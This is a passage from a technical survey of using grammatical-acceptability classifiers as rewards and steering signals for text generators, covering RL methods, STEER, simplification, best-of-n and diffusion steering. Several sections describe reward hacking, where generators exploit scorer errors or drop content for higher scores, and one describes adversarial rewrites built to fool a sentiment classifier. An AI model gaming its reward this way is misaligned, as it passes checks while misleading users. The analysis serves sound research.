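Here Rⱼ is the reward of output yⱼ, R̄ is the baseline and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ ln p(yⱼ|x) is the direction of parameter change that raises that output's log-probability fastest. The step makes A and B more likely and C less likely. B becomes more likely even though it leaves out the content, because its reward is above the group's average. If acceptability counted twice in the average that forms the reward, B's advantage would be +0.126 and A's +0.031, so the step would weight B's gradient about four times as heavily as A's.

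Without a baseline, all three rewards would be positive, and the step would raise the probability of all three outputs, including C. Over many samples the errors would cancel out, but training would be much noisier.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token shares the same advantage. The training step therefore makes "wireless" less likely in C, although the word is fine. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* avoids this by rewarding each token separately, which an acceptability scorer can't do. This took about 2.5 times fewer samples than a method that estimates each token's value by completing the sentence in several ways.

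The KL penalty is either deducted from the reward or added to the loss as a separate term. Suppose training has made B three times as likely as it was under the base model. With β = 0.1, the deduction is 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11. B's reward falls from 0.423 to 0.313, which is just below the new average if the rewards for A and C have not changed, so the next training step makes B slightly less likely.

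*Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also limits how much a large change in a token's probability can contribute to an update, and penalizes distance from a reference model at each token. The penalty is β(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token, so it is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

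Dividing by the standard deviation can undo a careful choice of reward. If acceptability is the only reward and two outputs score 0.990 and 0.999, their advantages become −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.1 and 0.9. Taking the logarithm of the scores first doesn't help, because the division rescales any difference between the two outputs to the same size. When the total includes other rewards that vary more, a small difference in acceptability still has only a small effect on the advantages.

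A pass mark has the opposite problem. If 95% of outputs pass, all eight outputs in a group will pass about two thirds of the time, and such a group gives the generator no training signal for fluency. Yu and colleagues found that the generator's final results got slightly worse when they began by training it on more than 20% of the available human rewrites. They suspect a similar effect, with more groups containing only good outputs.

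### STEER

In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) used an acceptability score at almost every stage of building a style-transfer system. They wanted to train one generator, GPT-2 Large (about 775 million parameters), to rewrite text from any style into any of eleven, including Shakespeare, the Bible, song lyrics and tweets, without human-written pairs to learn from.

They first made their own training pairs. A paraphrasing model rewrote each sentence while two other language models adjusted its choice of words. An "expert" had learned from text in the target style and an "anti-expert" from text in the source style. The probability of the next token was proportional to

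> P_base · ( P_expert / P_anti )^α

so a word that is common in the target style and rare in the source style became more likely. Hallinan and colleagues varied α between 0.2 and 0.6, sampled at several levels of randomness and produced far more pairs than they needed.

They then scored every pair by

> V = style strength × fluency × similarity

The fluency term is the probability of "acceptable" from a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on CoLA. The score V uses Krishna and colleagues' formula but replaces the yes/no judgements with probabilities, so a sentence with a 0.99 probability of being acceptable scores higher than one with 0.60. The 200,000 best pairs were kept for each target style, 2.2 million in all.

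Training began offline, on these stored pairs, because the paraphraser was too poor at style transfer to learn from its own attempts. It then continued online, with the generator adding new outputs to the pool every 2,500 steps. Hallinan and colleagues used Quark instead of the policy-gradient step described above. Quark sorts outputs by reward, here into five groups, and puts a token naming the group in front of each example. The generator then learns to predict the text through ordinary language-model training with a KL penalty. After training, a user supplies the token for the best group to get high-reward text. In the main version, each example carried three such tokens, one each for style, fluency and similarity.

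The results below are for text in the eleven styles, on a scale of 0 to 100. STRAP is Krishna and colleagues' system, and GPT-3's prompt contained ten examples of the target style.

| | STEER | STRAP | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score V | 34.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Style, automatic | 56.3 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| Fluency, automatic | 84.7 | 75.2 | 69.1 |
| Similarity, automatic | 73.0 | 62.4 | 67.4 |
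| Fluency, human | 94.5 | 91.5 | 96.3 |
| Similarity, human | 65.4 | 64.9 | 86.3 |

STEER's combined score was more than double that of a model 226 times its size. STEER also did well on formal and informal text from a question-and-answer website, which it had not seen in training. On that text, GPT-3 beat it only when the target style was Shakespeare.

The human ratings are less favorable to STEER. Three language-technology researchers rated 110 outputs from each system and found GPT-3 the most fluent of the three, while the CoLA-trained scorer had ranked it last. They also found that GPT-3 preserved meaning much better than STEER, again reversing the automatic order. STEER was trained on these automatic measures and GPT-3 was not, which probably explains part of the reversal. The scorer may also give low scores to GPT-3's imitations of unusual styles, since its versions of James Joyce averaged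 only 33.9.

STEER rewrote the informal source "Can't sleep at all. Smh." in the style of the 1990s and 2000s as "I mean, I can't sleep at all," which matched the style but dropped the "smh." GPT-3 wrote "I am unable to obtain any rest; shaking my head in disbelief," which kept the "smh" but missed the style.

STEER still led, 32.1 to 29.0, when Hallinan and colleagues combined the human ratings with the automatic style score. That result depends on the style classifier, which was hard to check by hand. When the same three researchers tried to identify the style of 110 sentences, they were right 40% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.5% of the time.

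Hallinan and colleagues also checked for reward hacking by repeating the evaluation with different measures, including TextAttack's acceptability classifier. STEER scored 29.4, STRAP 13.3 and the best GPT-3 setting 11.1. This result rules out tricks that work on only one set of classifiers. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because both acceptability classifiers were trained on CoLA and may share its gaps.

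After 15,000 training steps, the combined score was 19.9 with a single reward token for the product V and 27.4 with three separate tokens, which improved style, fluency and similarity. A plausible reason is that the product doesn't show what is wrong with an output. In the invented example above, faithful A and vague B have products of 0.486 and 0.423, so they could easily fall in the same group.

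The other comparison varied the number of stored pairs for each style. Performance was best with an intermediate number, presumably because a small set lacks variety and a large one includes worse pairs. Hallinan and colleagues did not report results without the fluency term, so the experiment doesn't show how much the acceptability score contributed.

### Text simplification with learned rewards

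Text simplification, which rewrites a sentence in easier language, has the same three-part reward, with simplicity in place of style. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) uses a weighted sum of simplicity, relevance and fluency, and computes the fluency term with a language model.

Nakamachi, Kajiwara and Arase (2020), in *Text Simplification with Reinforcement Learning using Supervised Rewards on Grammaticality, Meaning Preservation, and Simplicity*, replaced each part of the reward with a BERT model trained on human-labelled data. Their grammaticality model was trained on 1,518 sentences written by learners of English and rated from 1 to 4 by native speakers. Unlike a CoLA scorer, it estimates degrees of acceptability and was trained on errors that people made by accident.

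On new sentences from the same collection, the new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.726 with the human ratings, compared with −0.135 for a language model of the earlier kind. For similarity of meaning, the new model's correlation was 0.846, compared with 0.041 and 0.379 for two earlier rewards.

Nakamachi and colleagues then trained the same generator with their own reward and with the two earlier ones. They gave the three parts equal weight. To keep training stable, they mixed the reward loss with ordinary training on human simplifications:

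> loss = λ · reward loss + (1 − λ) · ordinary loss

with λ rising from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first ten passes through the data.

| | Grammaticality | Meaning | Simplicity | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.862 | 0.681 | 0.648 | not ranked |
| Zhang and Lapata's reward | 0.878 | 0.659 | 0.663 | 1.91 |
| A 2020 reward by Zhao and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 1.69 |
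| Nakamachi and colleagues' reward | 0.878 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 1.45 |

The first three columns come from Nakamachi and colleagues' own reward models. Human judges clearly preferred their system's outputs (a lower rank is better), but the new grammaticality reward can't be the reason, because all three rewards led to the same grammaticality. This was so even though one grammar measure matched human judgments far better than the other. Ordinary training on human sentences may have kept the grammar sound in every case.

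One source sentence says that some people are tired, that it shows in their voices, and that they are still on the "freedom highway". Training with either of the two earlier rewards produced "They are tired." Training with Nakamachi and colleagues' reward produced "They are tired and it shows in their voices." These outputs differ in meaning, but an acceptability scorer would probably score them about the same, so the content reward has to distinguish them.

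Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used no fluency term at all. Their reward is SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in a human simplification. Their model tended to keep writing until it reached the length limit, and the surplus text often raised SARI because it happened to contain some of the right words. They therefore multiplied the reward by a length penalty. For an output more than five words longer than the human version,

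> penalty = exp( −4 · extra words / words in the human version )

With the length penalty, a 30-word output keeps only 14% of its reward if the human wrote 20 words. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost half to 5% or less. An acceptability score averaged over sentences might not have kept outputs from running too long, since each extra sentence could be acceptable. After the model was trained on English examples, its SARI score rose from 43.3 to 44.5 on a set of Catalan sentences that experts had simplified.

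### Training with and without an acceptability reward

Bao and Carpuat's results show that an acceptability term may achieve little when stronger rewards conflict with it. They started from several base models, two of which could already paraphrase. Their acceptability measure gives an exact copy of the source a score of 100. Just lower-casing a comment and tidying its spaces and punctuation reduced the score to 90.1.

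The acceptability score of a BART model trained to paraphrase fell from 73.4 to 61.5 during reinforcement learning, even though the reward included acceptability. The reward gave three times as much weight to hiding the author, and the model improved at that task. The share of authors that an identification program listed among its top eight candidates fell from 18% to 4%.

Human raters judged 99 outputs from each of four systems. They found more grammatical paraphrases from the generator built on DIPPER, another paraphrasing model, than from round-trip translation through German. The automatic measure had ranked the two the other way round, with 63.3 for the DIPPER generator and 85.5 for round-trip translation. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the raters judged meaning and grammar together.

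GPT-2, which Bao and Carpuat had not taught to paraphrase, failed in a different way. Its rewrites had the highest acceptability (76.7) and similarity (78.6) of the four trained generators, but they were almost five times as long as the originals. The generator copied part of the comment and then continued with fluent text on related subjects, even though a guardrail was meant to give zero reward to any rewrite more than 1.4 times the length of its source.

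Among more recent systems, the adversarial translation generator of Zogaj and colleagues from 2026 includes a CoLA-trained term in its weighted sum. Others have left fluency to the base model. Yu and colleagues' generator, which removes insults from sentences, was rewarded only for being non-toxic and for keeping the meaning. They used a CoLA-trained classifier purely for evaluation:

| | Non-toxic | Similarity | Judged acceptable |
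|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt | 66.3% | 58.6 | 96.7% |
| The same model trained only on human rewrites | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% |
| Trained on some human rewrites, then with GRPO | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% |

Acceptability fell during training but stopped at the level of the human rewrites. Yu and colleagues credit the KL penalty and the limit on large changes. An acceptability reward could presumably have kept the figure above 90%, but it is not obvious that this would have been an improvement. People who rewrite rude comments while preserving their tone produce text that the scorer rejects about one time in eight, and the prompted model that scored highest on acceptability kept the least of the meaning. (It also refused to answer for 213 of the 671 comments, which the similarity and acceptability figures leave out.)

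Similarly, the system in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) adds three weighted rewards, none of which is an acceptability score. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) does not optimise fluency directly in any part of training, even though its main aim is fluency in less widely used languages. Its reward comes from a language model that judges the overall quality of an answer, on criteria such as correctness, safety and conciseness.

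A scorer makes more sense as the main reward when grammar itself is the subject of study. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning* (2026) trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them in ways modelled on parents' reactions. To estimate the best that feedback could do, the researchers also used a reward from a classifier trained on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ran up to 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning and kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward. Choosing a checkpoint this way is risky with a fluency reward, because the one with the highest reward may be the one that most exploits the scorer's mistakes.

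## Choosing and steering outputs with the score at generation time

Best-of-n and steering cost extra computation for every text, but because neither retrains the generator, the designer can change the reward at any time.

### Best-of-n

Suppose a generator writes an acceptable text with probability p. If the n draws in best-of-n are independent, the chance that at least one of them is acceptable is

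> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, the chance rises from 30% for one draw to 76% for four and 94% for eight.

Real gains can be smaller than the formula predicts. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model called MDLM. A CoLA-trained scorer accepted 28.9% of its texts. Best-of-four raised this to 59.4%, short of the predicted 74%. Some prompts are probably much harder for the model than others, and extra draws help little on the hardest.

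Best-of-n limits how far the output distribution can move from the base model's. An output can win only if the generator draws it, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. Most candidates will therefore be about as relevant to the prompt as the generator's ordinary outputs. But the choice among them depends only on acceptability. Given the three formal rewrites of the wifi complaint, best-of-three would pick the fluent but vague one, which scored 0.99.

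The method also wastes computation, because it finishes every text, including those that went wrong early on.

### Steering a text while the model writes it

Steering drops bad texts before they are finished. This is hard with an ordinary language model, which generates text from left to right, because a scorer trained on whole sentences has to score only the beginning of one. Steering is easier with diffusion language models, which start with all words masked or with random noise and produce readable text over hundreds of steps. At any step, the model can predict all the missing words at once, and the scorer can score the resulting rough draft.

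Singhal and colleagues steer such a model as follows:

1. Start k texts for the same prompt.
2. At regular intervals, have the model complete each text as a rough draft, and compute the draft's reward.
3. Give each text the weight exp( λ · (reward now − reward at the last check) ).
4. Draw k texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Promising texts may be copied several times, and others disappear.
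5. After the last step, keep the finished text with the highest reward.

The number λ sets the strength of the steering and equals 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptability score, a text's weight is the ratio of its new score to its old one, raised to the power λ. Here is one check with invented scores:

| Partial text | Last draft's score | New draft's score | Share of weight, λ = 1 | Share of weight, λ = 10 |
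|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 36% | 94% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 27% | 5% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 23% | 1% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 14% | under 0.1% |

With λ = 10, all four new texts would be copies of A about 78% of the time. In those cases, they could differ only in the words generated later.

The intermediate scores cancel out over a whole run. If A's drafts go from 0.50 to 0.80 and then to 0.90, the two ratios multiply to 0.90/0.50, and the 0.80 cancels. With enough texts, the method therefore samples from the ideal distribution p* that reward training also aims for. A misleading draft can have a lasting effect when there are only four texts, because the program can't recover a text it has dropped.

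### Acceptability and perplexity as steering signals

Singhal and colleagues steered two diffusion models, SSD-LM with 355 million parameters and MDLM with 170 million. For each of 15 short prompts, they generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens, with λ = 10 and about 50 checks per text. The three rewards were the score from TextAttack's RoBERTa-base, perplexity under GPT-2, and perplexity under a model that predicts each word from the two before it. The table reports perplexity under a larger version of GPT-2, and "accepted" is the acceptance figure from TextAttack's scorer.

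| | SSD-LM perplexity | SSD-LM accepted | MDLM perplexity | MDLM accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 23.2 | 68.3% | 85.3 | 28.9% |
| Acceptability, best-of-4 | 19.2 | 93.8% | 71.4 | 59.4% |
| Acceptability, best-of-8 | 18.4 | 97.2% | 68.2 | 73.1% |
| Acceptability, steering 4 texts | 17.4 | 95.7% | 73.6 | 69.8% |
| GPT-2 perplexity, steering 4 texts | 11.0 | 80.0% | 49.0 | 39.8% |
| Simple-model perplexity, steering 4 texts | 14.1 | 77.4% | 40.3 | 37.0% |

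Each kind of reward mainly improved its own measure. Steering MDLM by acceptability raised acceptance by 41 points but lowered perplexity by only 14%. Steering it by GPT-2 perplexity lowered perplexity by 43% but raised acceptance by only 11 points. The two signals therefore overlap only partly. The experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show which reward made the text more fluent to readers.

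GPT2-medium, an ordinary left-to-right model the same size as SSD-LM, had a perplexity of 14.1 and an acceptance rate of 87.6%. SSD-LM beat it only on acceptance when steered by acceptability, and only on perplexity when steered by GPT-2 perplexity. The perplexity comparison slightly favours SSD-LM, which sampled from a much narrower range of likely words. Since every continuation stops at 50 tokens, many of GPT2-medium's texts presumably break off in mid-sentence. If so, the scorer often accepts texts that end this way.

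The steered acceptance rates are not reliable measures of acceptability, because the scorer that measured them also selected the texts. If a generator wrote only unacceptable text and the scorer wrongly passed a third of it, with independent errors, the measured acceptance rate would be 33% for single outputs and 80% for best-of-four. Steering by the score can inflate the measured rate in the same way.

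Perplexity was not the reward in the acceptability runs, so it is a better check on them. SSD-LM's perplexity fell from 23.2 to 17.4, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real, although perplexity favours predictable text. Giving SSD-LM ten times as many steps and no reward lowered its perplexity nearly as much, to 18.8, and raised acceptance to 76.6%. For MDLM, steering gave acceptance ten points higher than best-of-four but slightly worse perplexity, so the gain may come more from the scorer's quirks than from better text.

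In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues did use a held-out evaluator. They steered MDLM towards toxic text, to study how a model can be made to produce it, and measured the results with both the classifier that supplied the reward and a second one. With four texts, the reward classifier labelled 23.0% of outputs toxic and the held-out one 29.0%. With eight texts and more drafts per check, the figures were 64.7% and 51.7%. The held-out figure rose less, so part of the later gain probably came from features that only the reward classifier responds to. The same could easily happen when an acceptability classifier supplies the reward.

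Singhal and colleagues write that steering SSD-LM beats best-of-n even when best-of-n samples twice as many texts, but in their results table best-of-eight has the higher acceptance rate for both SSD-LM and MDLM. Steering also calls the scorer far more often. For MDLM, it scored four drafts of each of four texts at each of 50 checks, or about 800 drafts per output, whereas best-of-eight scores eight texts.

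Steering is much more useful when the base model rarely produces what the designer wants. MDLM writes toxic text about 0.3% of the time, so it takes more than 300 draws on average to get one toxic output. Best-of-eight raised the rate to only 3.7%, while steering eight texts raised it to 53.4%. The same model takes between three and four draws on average to produce an acceptable text. With a modern generator, nearly every draw is acceptable, so neither method can improve the results much.

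### Tree search and repetitive text

Steering relies on drafts, and early drafts are poor. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) tested one-step guesses of this kind on simple two-dimensional data. The guesses were fairly accurate near the end of generation but almost random at the start, when the output is least settled.

Their alternative, tree search, scores only finished texts. The program generates a complete text and stores its intermediate stages as a branch of a tree. It then uses the text's reward to improve its estimate of how good each stage on that branch is. For the next text, it picks a stage that has led to good results, with a bonus for stages it has rarely tried, and generates a new ending from there. The search can continue for as long as the designer allows.

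Jain and colleagues tested this with MDLM on the same 15 prompts, with three completions of 64 tokens each. The reward was the logarithm of the acceptability score from TextAttack's RoBERTa-base. Tree search reached the highest rewards, and matched best-of-n with up to five times less computation. Its outputs also stayed diverse, while those from steering became less so, which they attributed to over-optimisation. To measure diversity, they counted the distinct three-word sequences within each text, so a low count means that the text repeats itself. The classifier therefore seems to have scored some repetitive passages highly, even though CoLA-trained classifiers can catch cruder repetition.

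The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering. Jain and colleagues weighted each partial text by the best reward any of its drafts had reached, whereas for text Singhal and colleagues used the change in reward. In their image experiments, Singhal and colleagues found that weighting by the best reward left less variety. Their acceptability steering barely increased repetition in text. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 92% to 90% for SSD-LM and from 94% to 91% for MDLM. The amount of computation also differed, as Jain and colleagues show sample texts from runs of 262,144 model calls per prompt, enough for about 4,000 ordinary completions, while Singhal and colleagues steered four texts at a time.

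It is also unclear why tree search avoided the repetition. For image generation, Jain and colleagues credit their method's averaging of rewards over a branch, which limits the effect of a single image with an unusually high score. For text, they passed back only the highest reward, which removes that protection. The remaining possible explanation is that every ending comes from the base model, with no copying of favoured drafts along the way.

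In an appendix, Jain and colleagues say they found this acceptability scorer "more robust to reward-hacking than alternatives". They don't name the alternatives or report an experiment that compares them. The remark is useful as the experience of people who tried several rewards, but it is weak evidence that the scorer is robust, especially since steering with it produced repetitive text in the same paper.

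### When more computation lowers acceptance

Dang and colleagues use particle Gibbs sampling, which repeats the steering process several times. After each pass, it picks one finished text at random, favouring those with high rewards, and keeps the whole sequence of steps that produced it. That sequence takes one of the k places in the next pass, alongside new texts, so a good text can survive from pass to pass until a better one replaces it.

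Their main acceptability experiment used one such pass, with MDLM, the usual prompts and texts of up to 50 tokens. The columns give the number of texts the program worked on per output.

| | 4 texts | 16 texts | 64 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 71.3% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Steering, random drafts | 48.4% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Steering, high-probability drafts | 66.6% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Steering, high-probability drafts and re-masking | 91.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
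| Particle Gibbs, random drafts | 29.8% | 80.0% | 89.4% |
| Particle Gibbs, high-probability drafts and re-masking | 77.3% | 97.3% | 99.1% |

"Random drafts" fill each gap by sampling from the model's predictions, while "high-probability drafts" favour the most likely ones. Re-masking lets the model erase words and fill the gaps again. The type of draft and the use of re-masking mattered more than the choice between steering and particle Gibbs. With random drafts and no re-masking, ordinary best-of-n beat both methods. A random draft often contains words that clash with each other, so its score may be a poor guide to the finished text.

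Singhal and colleagues got 69.8% by steering four texts and 59.4% with best-of-four. Dang and colleagues adapted that group's code, reran both methods on the same model, and found the opposite order, with 48.4% for steering and 71.3% for best-of-four. The ranking evidently depends on details of the set-up, so best-of-n is worth trying on your own generator before you steer with an acceptability score.

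In an appendix, Dang and colleagues tried larger budgets on texts of 128 tokens. With four passes, the results were:

| Texts over all passes | Acceptable | Toxic | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 89.7% | 59.0% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 88.7% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| 128 | 83.3% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| 256 | 73.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Each column heading names the property the program steered towards. More computation helped with toxicity and did not hurt sentiment, but acceptance fell by almost 17 points. Acceptance also fell with a single pass, from 87.3% to 78.7%. If each figure is based on 300 texts, as in the main experiment, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

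The score itself went down, so this is not ordinary reward hacking. Dang and colleagues don't explain the fall. With more texts competing, the one selected at each check may more often be one whose draft the scorer has overrated. Toxicity and sentiment might be affected less because a few strong words can determine them early and remain in the text. Acceptability depends on all the words fitting together, so a later word can spoil a good draft.

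Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because adding a finished candidate never lowers the highest score. As a precaution, a designer could add a few unsteered texts to the steered ones and choose among them all at the end.

### Correcting words late

A masked diffusion model normally can't change a word once it has filled it in, so an early mistake stays in the text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, interrupt the process at chosen steps, mask some of the words again and let the model refill them. If the old version had an estimated reward r and the new one r′, the program accepts the new version with probability

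> min( 1, exp( (r′ − r)/α ) )

The search always accepts a version that raises the acceptability score. With α = 0.1, the value used, it also accepts 61% of versions that lower the score from 0.80 to 0.75, and 5% of those that lower it from 0.80 to 0.50. Occasionally accepting a lower score keeps the search from getting stuck on a mediocre text.

With MDLM, refinement at twice the cost of ordinary generation reached higher acceptability than steering or best-of-n did at 32 times the cost. Lee and colleagues also tested when to refine, either at a single point or evenly throughout:

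| When the program refines | Acceptable | Toxic | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 90% of steps left | 23.3% | 7.0% | 30.5% | 68.9 |
| With 50% of steps left | 48.6% | 16.3% | 32.1% | 52.2 |
| With 10% of steps left | 87.0% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 39.5 |
| Evenly throughout | 83.0% | 65.0% | 97.0% | 18.4 |

Acceptability was the only reward for which one late round of corrections worked better than spreading refinement evenly through generation. Most of the words are in place by then, so the draft's score is more reliable. Sentiment seems to depend on what the text is about, which is hard to change so late. A designer who wants to repair grammar without changing the content might therefore apply the acceptability score only near the end, though Lee and colleagues did not measure whether late refinement preserves content.

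They repeated the main comparison with LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model, and best-of-n improved acceptability more than refinement did. They attribute this to LLaDA already writing well-formed text, so that correcting unstable drafts achieves less. That explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they varied how to divide a fixed budget on LLaDA, one round of refinement with 32 candidates produced acceptable text 8.7% of the time, against 85.3% for eight rounds with four candidates each. If LLaDA's text were well-formed to begin with, even a useless round of refinement should have left more than 8.7% of it acceptable.

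Lee and colleagues left particle Gibbs out of their MDLM comparison because their version's results differed so much from the published ones.

Two of Lee and colleagues' six samples of acceptability-guided text contain invented words, a kind of error that CoLA's compilers removed from their dataset. One describes a painting lit by a "stucceos ceiling", and an MDLM text about journalism uses the word "cofficial" twice. A LLaDA text about a lake in Georgia reads like an encyclopedia entry and cites a source with a retrieval date, but it wrongly states that the Ocmulgee River flows into the Savannah. Lee and colleagues don't give the samples' scores. Singhal, Jain, Dang and their colleagues also steered with TextAttack's classifier, so any kind of error it misses would affect all of their results.

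### Learning how to mix the score with other signals

Acceptability and perplexity each miss much of what the other detects, so a designer may want to steer by both and must then decide how to combine them. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) propose learning the combination from a small set of trusted judgements. Their method, MARTINI, takes several easy-to-compute scores for each text and fits a function that predicts a judgement that is harder to obtain, such as a human rating. The program then steers by the predicted rating and needs no further human judgements.

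If the trusted judgements are numbers, the function is fitted to minimise the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If they are rankings, it is fitted to maximise the probability of the observed rankings. The function can be a weighted sum or a small neural network.

A neural network that combines acceptability and perplexity scores could learn to penalize text with suspiciously low perplexity, which a weighted sum with positive weights cannot do. For example, "It was nice. It was nice. It was nice." could beat a livelier passage on both scores, even though readers would prefer the livelier one. The weighted sum would then rank the repetitive passage higher, whatever the weights.

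Sargood and colleagues also prove a limit on what any mixture can achieve:

> average squared error = v + average squared distance from the best possible prediction

Here v is the part of the variation in true ratings that the automatic scores can't explain. A better fit shrinks the second term, but only more informative scores can reduce v. The RuCoLA-trained classifier has a correlation of 0.354 with human rankings, so roughly seven eighths of the variation would remain unexplained however a designer rescaled its score.

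Prediction error translates directly into steering error when steering is weak. If q* is the distribution that steering by the true rating would produce, and q is the one that steering by the mixture produces, then for small λ

> KL( q* ‖ q ) ≈ (λ²/2) · average squared error

provided that the predicted and true ratings have the same average. Doubling the strength of steering therefore makes the divergence about four times as large. Even an imperfect mixture raises the average true rating if λ is small enough and the mixture is close to the best possible prediction, as long as the cheap scores carry some information about that rating. In Sargood and colleagues' language experiments, learned mixtures brought the generator closer to q*. The approximation need not hold at the strength of λ = 10 that Singhal and colleagues used with acceptability.

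## How optimising the score can favour well-formed text over content

An acceptability scorer evaluates only the generated text, not its source. "Your appointment has changed" gets the same score whether the source message was about an appointment or a parking fine. Training a generator on that score alone therefore doesn't teach it what to say, and it can learn to replace the right answer with any sentence that scores higher.

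### What happens to a faithful output

Let s(y) be the acceptability score of an output y. If this score is the whole reward, the optimal generator under a KL penalty has these odds between two outputs for the same prompt x:

> p*(y₁|x) / p*(y₂|x) = ( p₀(y₁|x) / p₀(y₂|x) ) · exp( ( s(y₁) − s(y₂) ) / β )

The prompt affects only the first factor on the right, the base model's odds. Optimising acceptability leaves those odds unchanged when the outputs score equally, so it does not in itself penalise content. It shifts the odds away from the faithful output when that output has the lower score.

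In an invented example, a hospital wants to make its text messages more formal, and the source message is "scanner's broken so we've put you down for thursday instead". The generator can write "Your appointment is now Thursday, the scanner being broken", which is faithful and scores 0.80, or "Your appointment has changed", which is vague and scores 0.98. The base model is four times as likely to produce the faithful version as the vague one.

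| β | Odds, faithful to vague | Share of faithful outputs | Average acceptability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 4.0 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 74% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 40% | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.96 |

For β = 0.1, the second factor is exp(−0.18/0.1) ≈ 0.165, and four times that is 0.66. The two versions are equally likely when β is about 0.13. A developer who watched only the last column would see steady improvement.

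Best-of-n sampling has the same effect. It keeps the faithful version only if every draw is faithful, which happens 41% of the time with four draws and 17% of the time with eight. Best-of-four therefore does about as much harm here as training with β = 0.1.

With a pass mark, the result depends on where the mark is set. At 0.5, both versions pass and the odds stay at 4 to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves more generally that, as β shrinks, the ideal generator approaches the base model with the failing outputs removed and the others in their original proportions. But at a pass mark of 0.95, only the vague version passes, and with β = 0.1 the faithful share drops to about 0.02%.

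Faithful outputs may often score lower because they have to include the source's names, figures and conditions, each of which can reduce the score. In Yu and colleagues' detoxification experiment, the prompted model preserved the least meaning, yet the classifier labelled its outputs acceptable more often than it did the human rewrites.

### Content gaps and scoring errors

High-scoring text can be bad for two reasons. The first is a content gap. In the hospital example, the high score is correct because "Your appointment has changed" is a good English sentence, but it doesn't tell the patient the day. The second is a scoring error, where the scorer gives a high score to text that speakers would reject, such as a sentence that stops halfway.

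Better labels or a larger encoder can reduce an acceptability classifier's scoring errors, but even a perfect classifier would not measure whether the text has the right content. That requires a reward that compares the output with the source or the question.

Rony and colleagues report that their CoLA-trained classifier misjudged about one in five sentences (80.6% accuracy) from publications outside its training set. Optimisation can push the error rate higher in practice because it favours outputs that the scorer overrates. Text accepted by the parser that supplies the reward but not by a separately trained parser is one sign of this, and *SAGA* looks for it in Nordic languages.

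### A paraphraser trained to change a classifier's verdict

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to rewrite sentences so that a sentiment classifier would label them differently but their meaning would stay the same. The training included an acceptability check, and they recorded what the generator produced. They started with a paraphrasing model and trained it on 2,972 film review extracts and, separately, on 1,370 fragments of financial news.

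The reward was 35 times the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original verdict, up to a maximum of 10. A drop of 0.2 earned 7 points, and anything above about 0.29 earned the full 10. A rewrite got nothing unless it passed every one of these checks:

- an acceptability score of at least 0.5
- a similarity in meaning to the original of at least 0.8
- a probability below 0.2, according to a third model, that it contradicted the original

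The acceptability scorer, named in the appendix, was TextAttack's CoLA-trained version of ALBERT, a small relative of BERT. The model file is 47 megabytes. Roth and colleagues chose small models because they had limited memory, and they say larger ones would do better.

Training improved results on the automatic measure, the share of extracts for which at least one candidate passed the checks and changed the verdict. With 48 candidates per sentence and the best settings, this share rose from 14.5% to 85.5% for film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% for financial news.

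During training the generator tried much more than paraphrasing. Roth and colleagues illustrate its behaviour with one review, "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye":

| Type of change | What the generator did |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | Wrote "strike" for "hit"; moved phrases around |
| Losing content | Stopped after "well-intentioned"; wrote only "safe conduct." |
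| Reversing content | Left out "fails to", so that the film hits the bull's-eye; wrote "fails to fail to hit" |
| Adding material | Ended with "and and and and and and"; repeated "entertainment bull's-eye"; gave a telephone number twice; asked "but why?"; put "although" at the start and "nonetheless" at the end |
| Damaging the form | Left out small words ("safe conduct ambitious well-intentioned bull's-eye"); scattered capitals, punctuation and odd characters; switched to French for "ambitieux et" |

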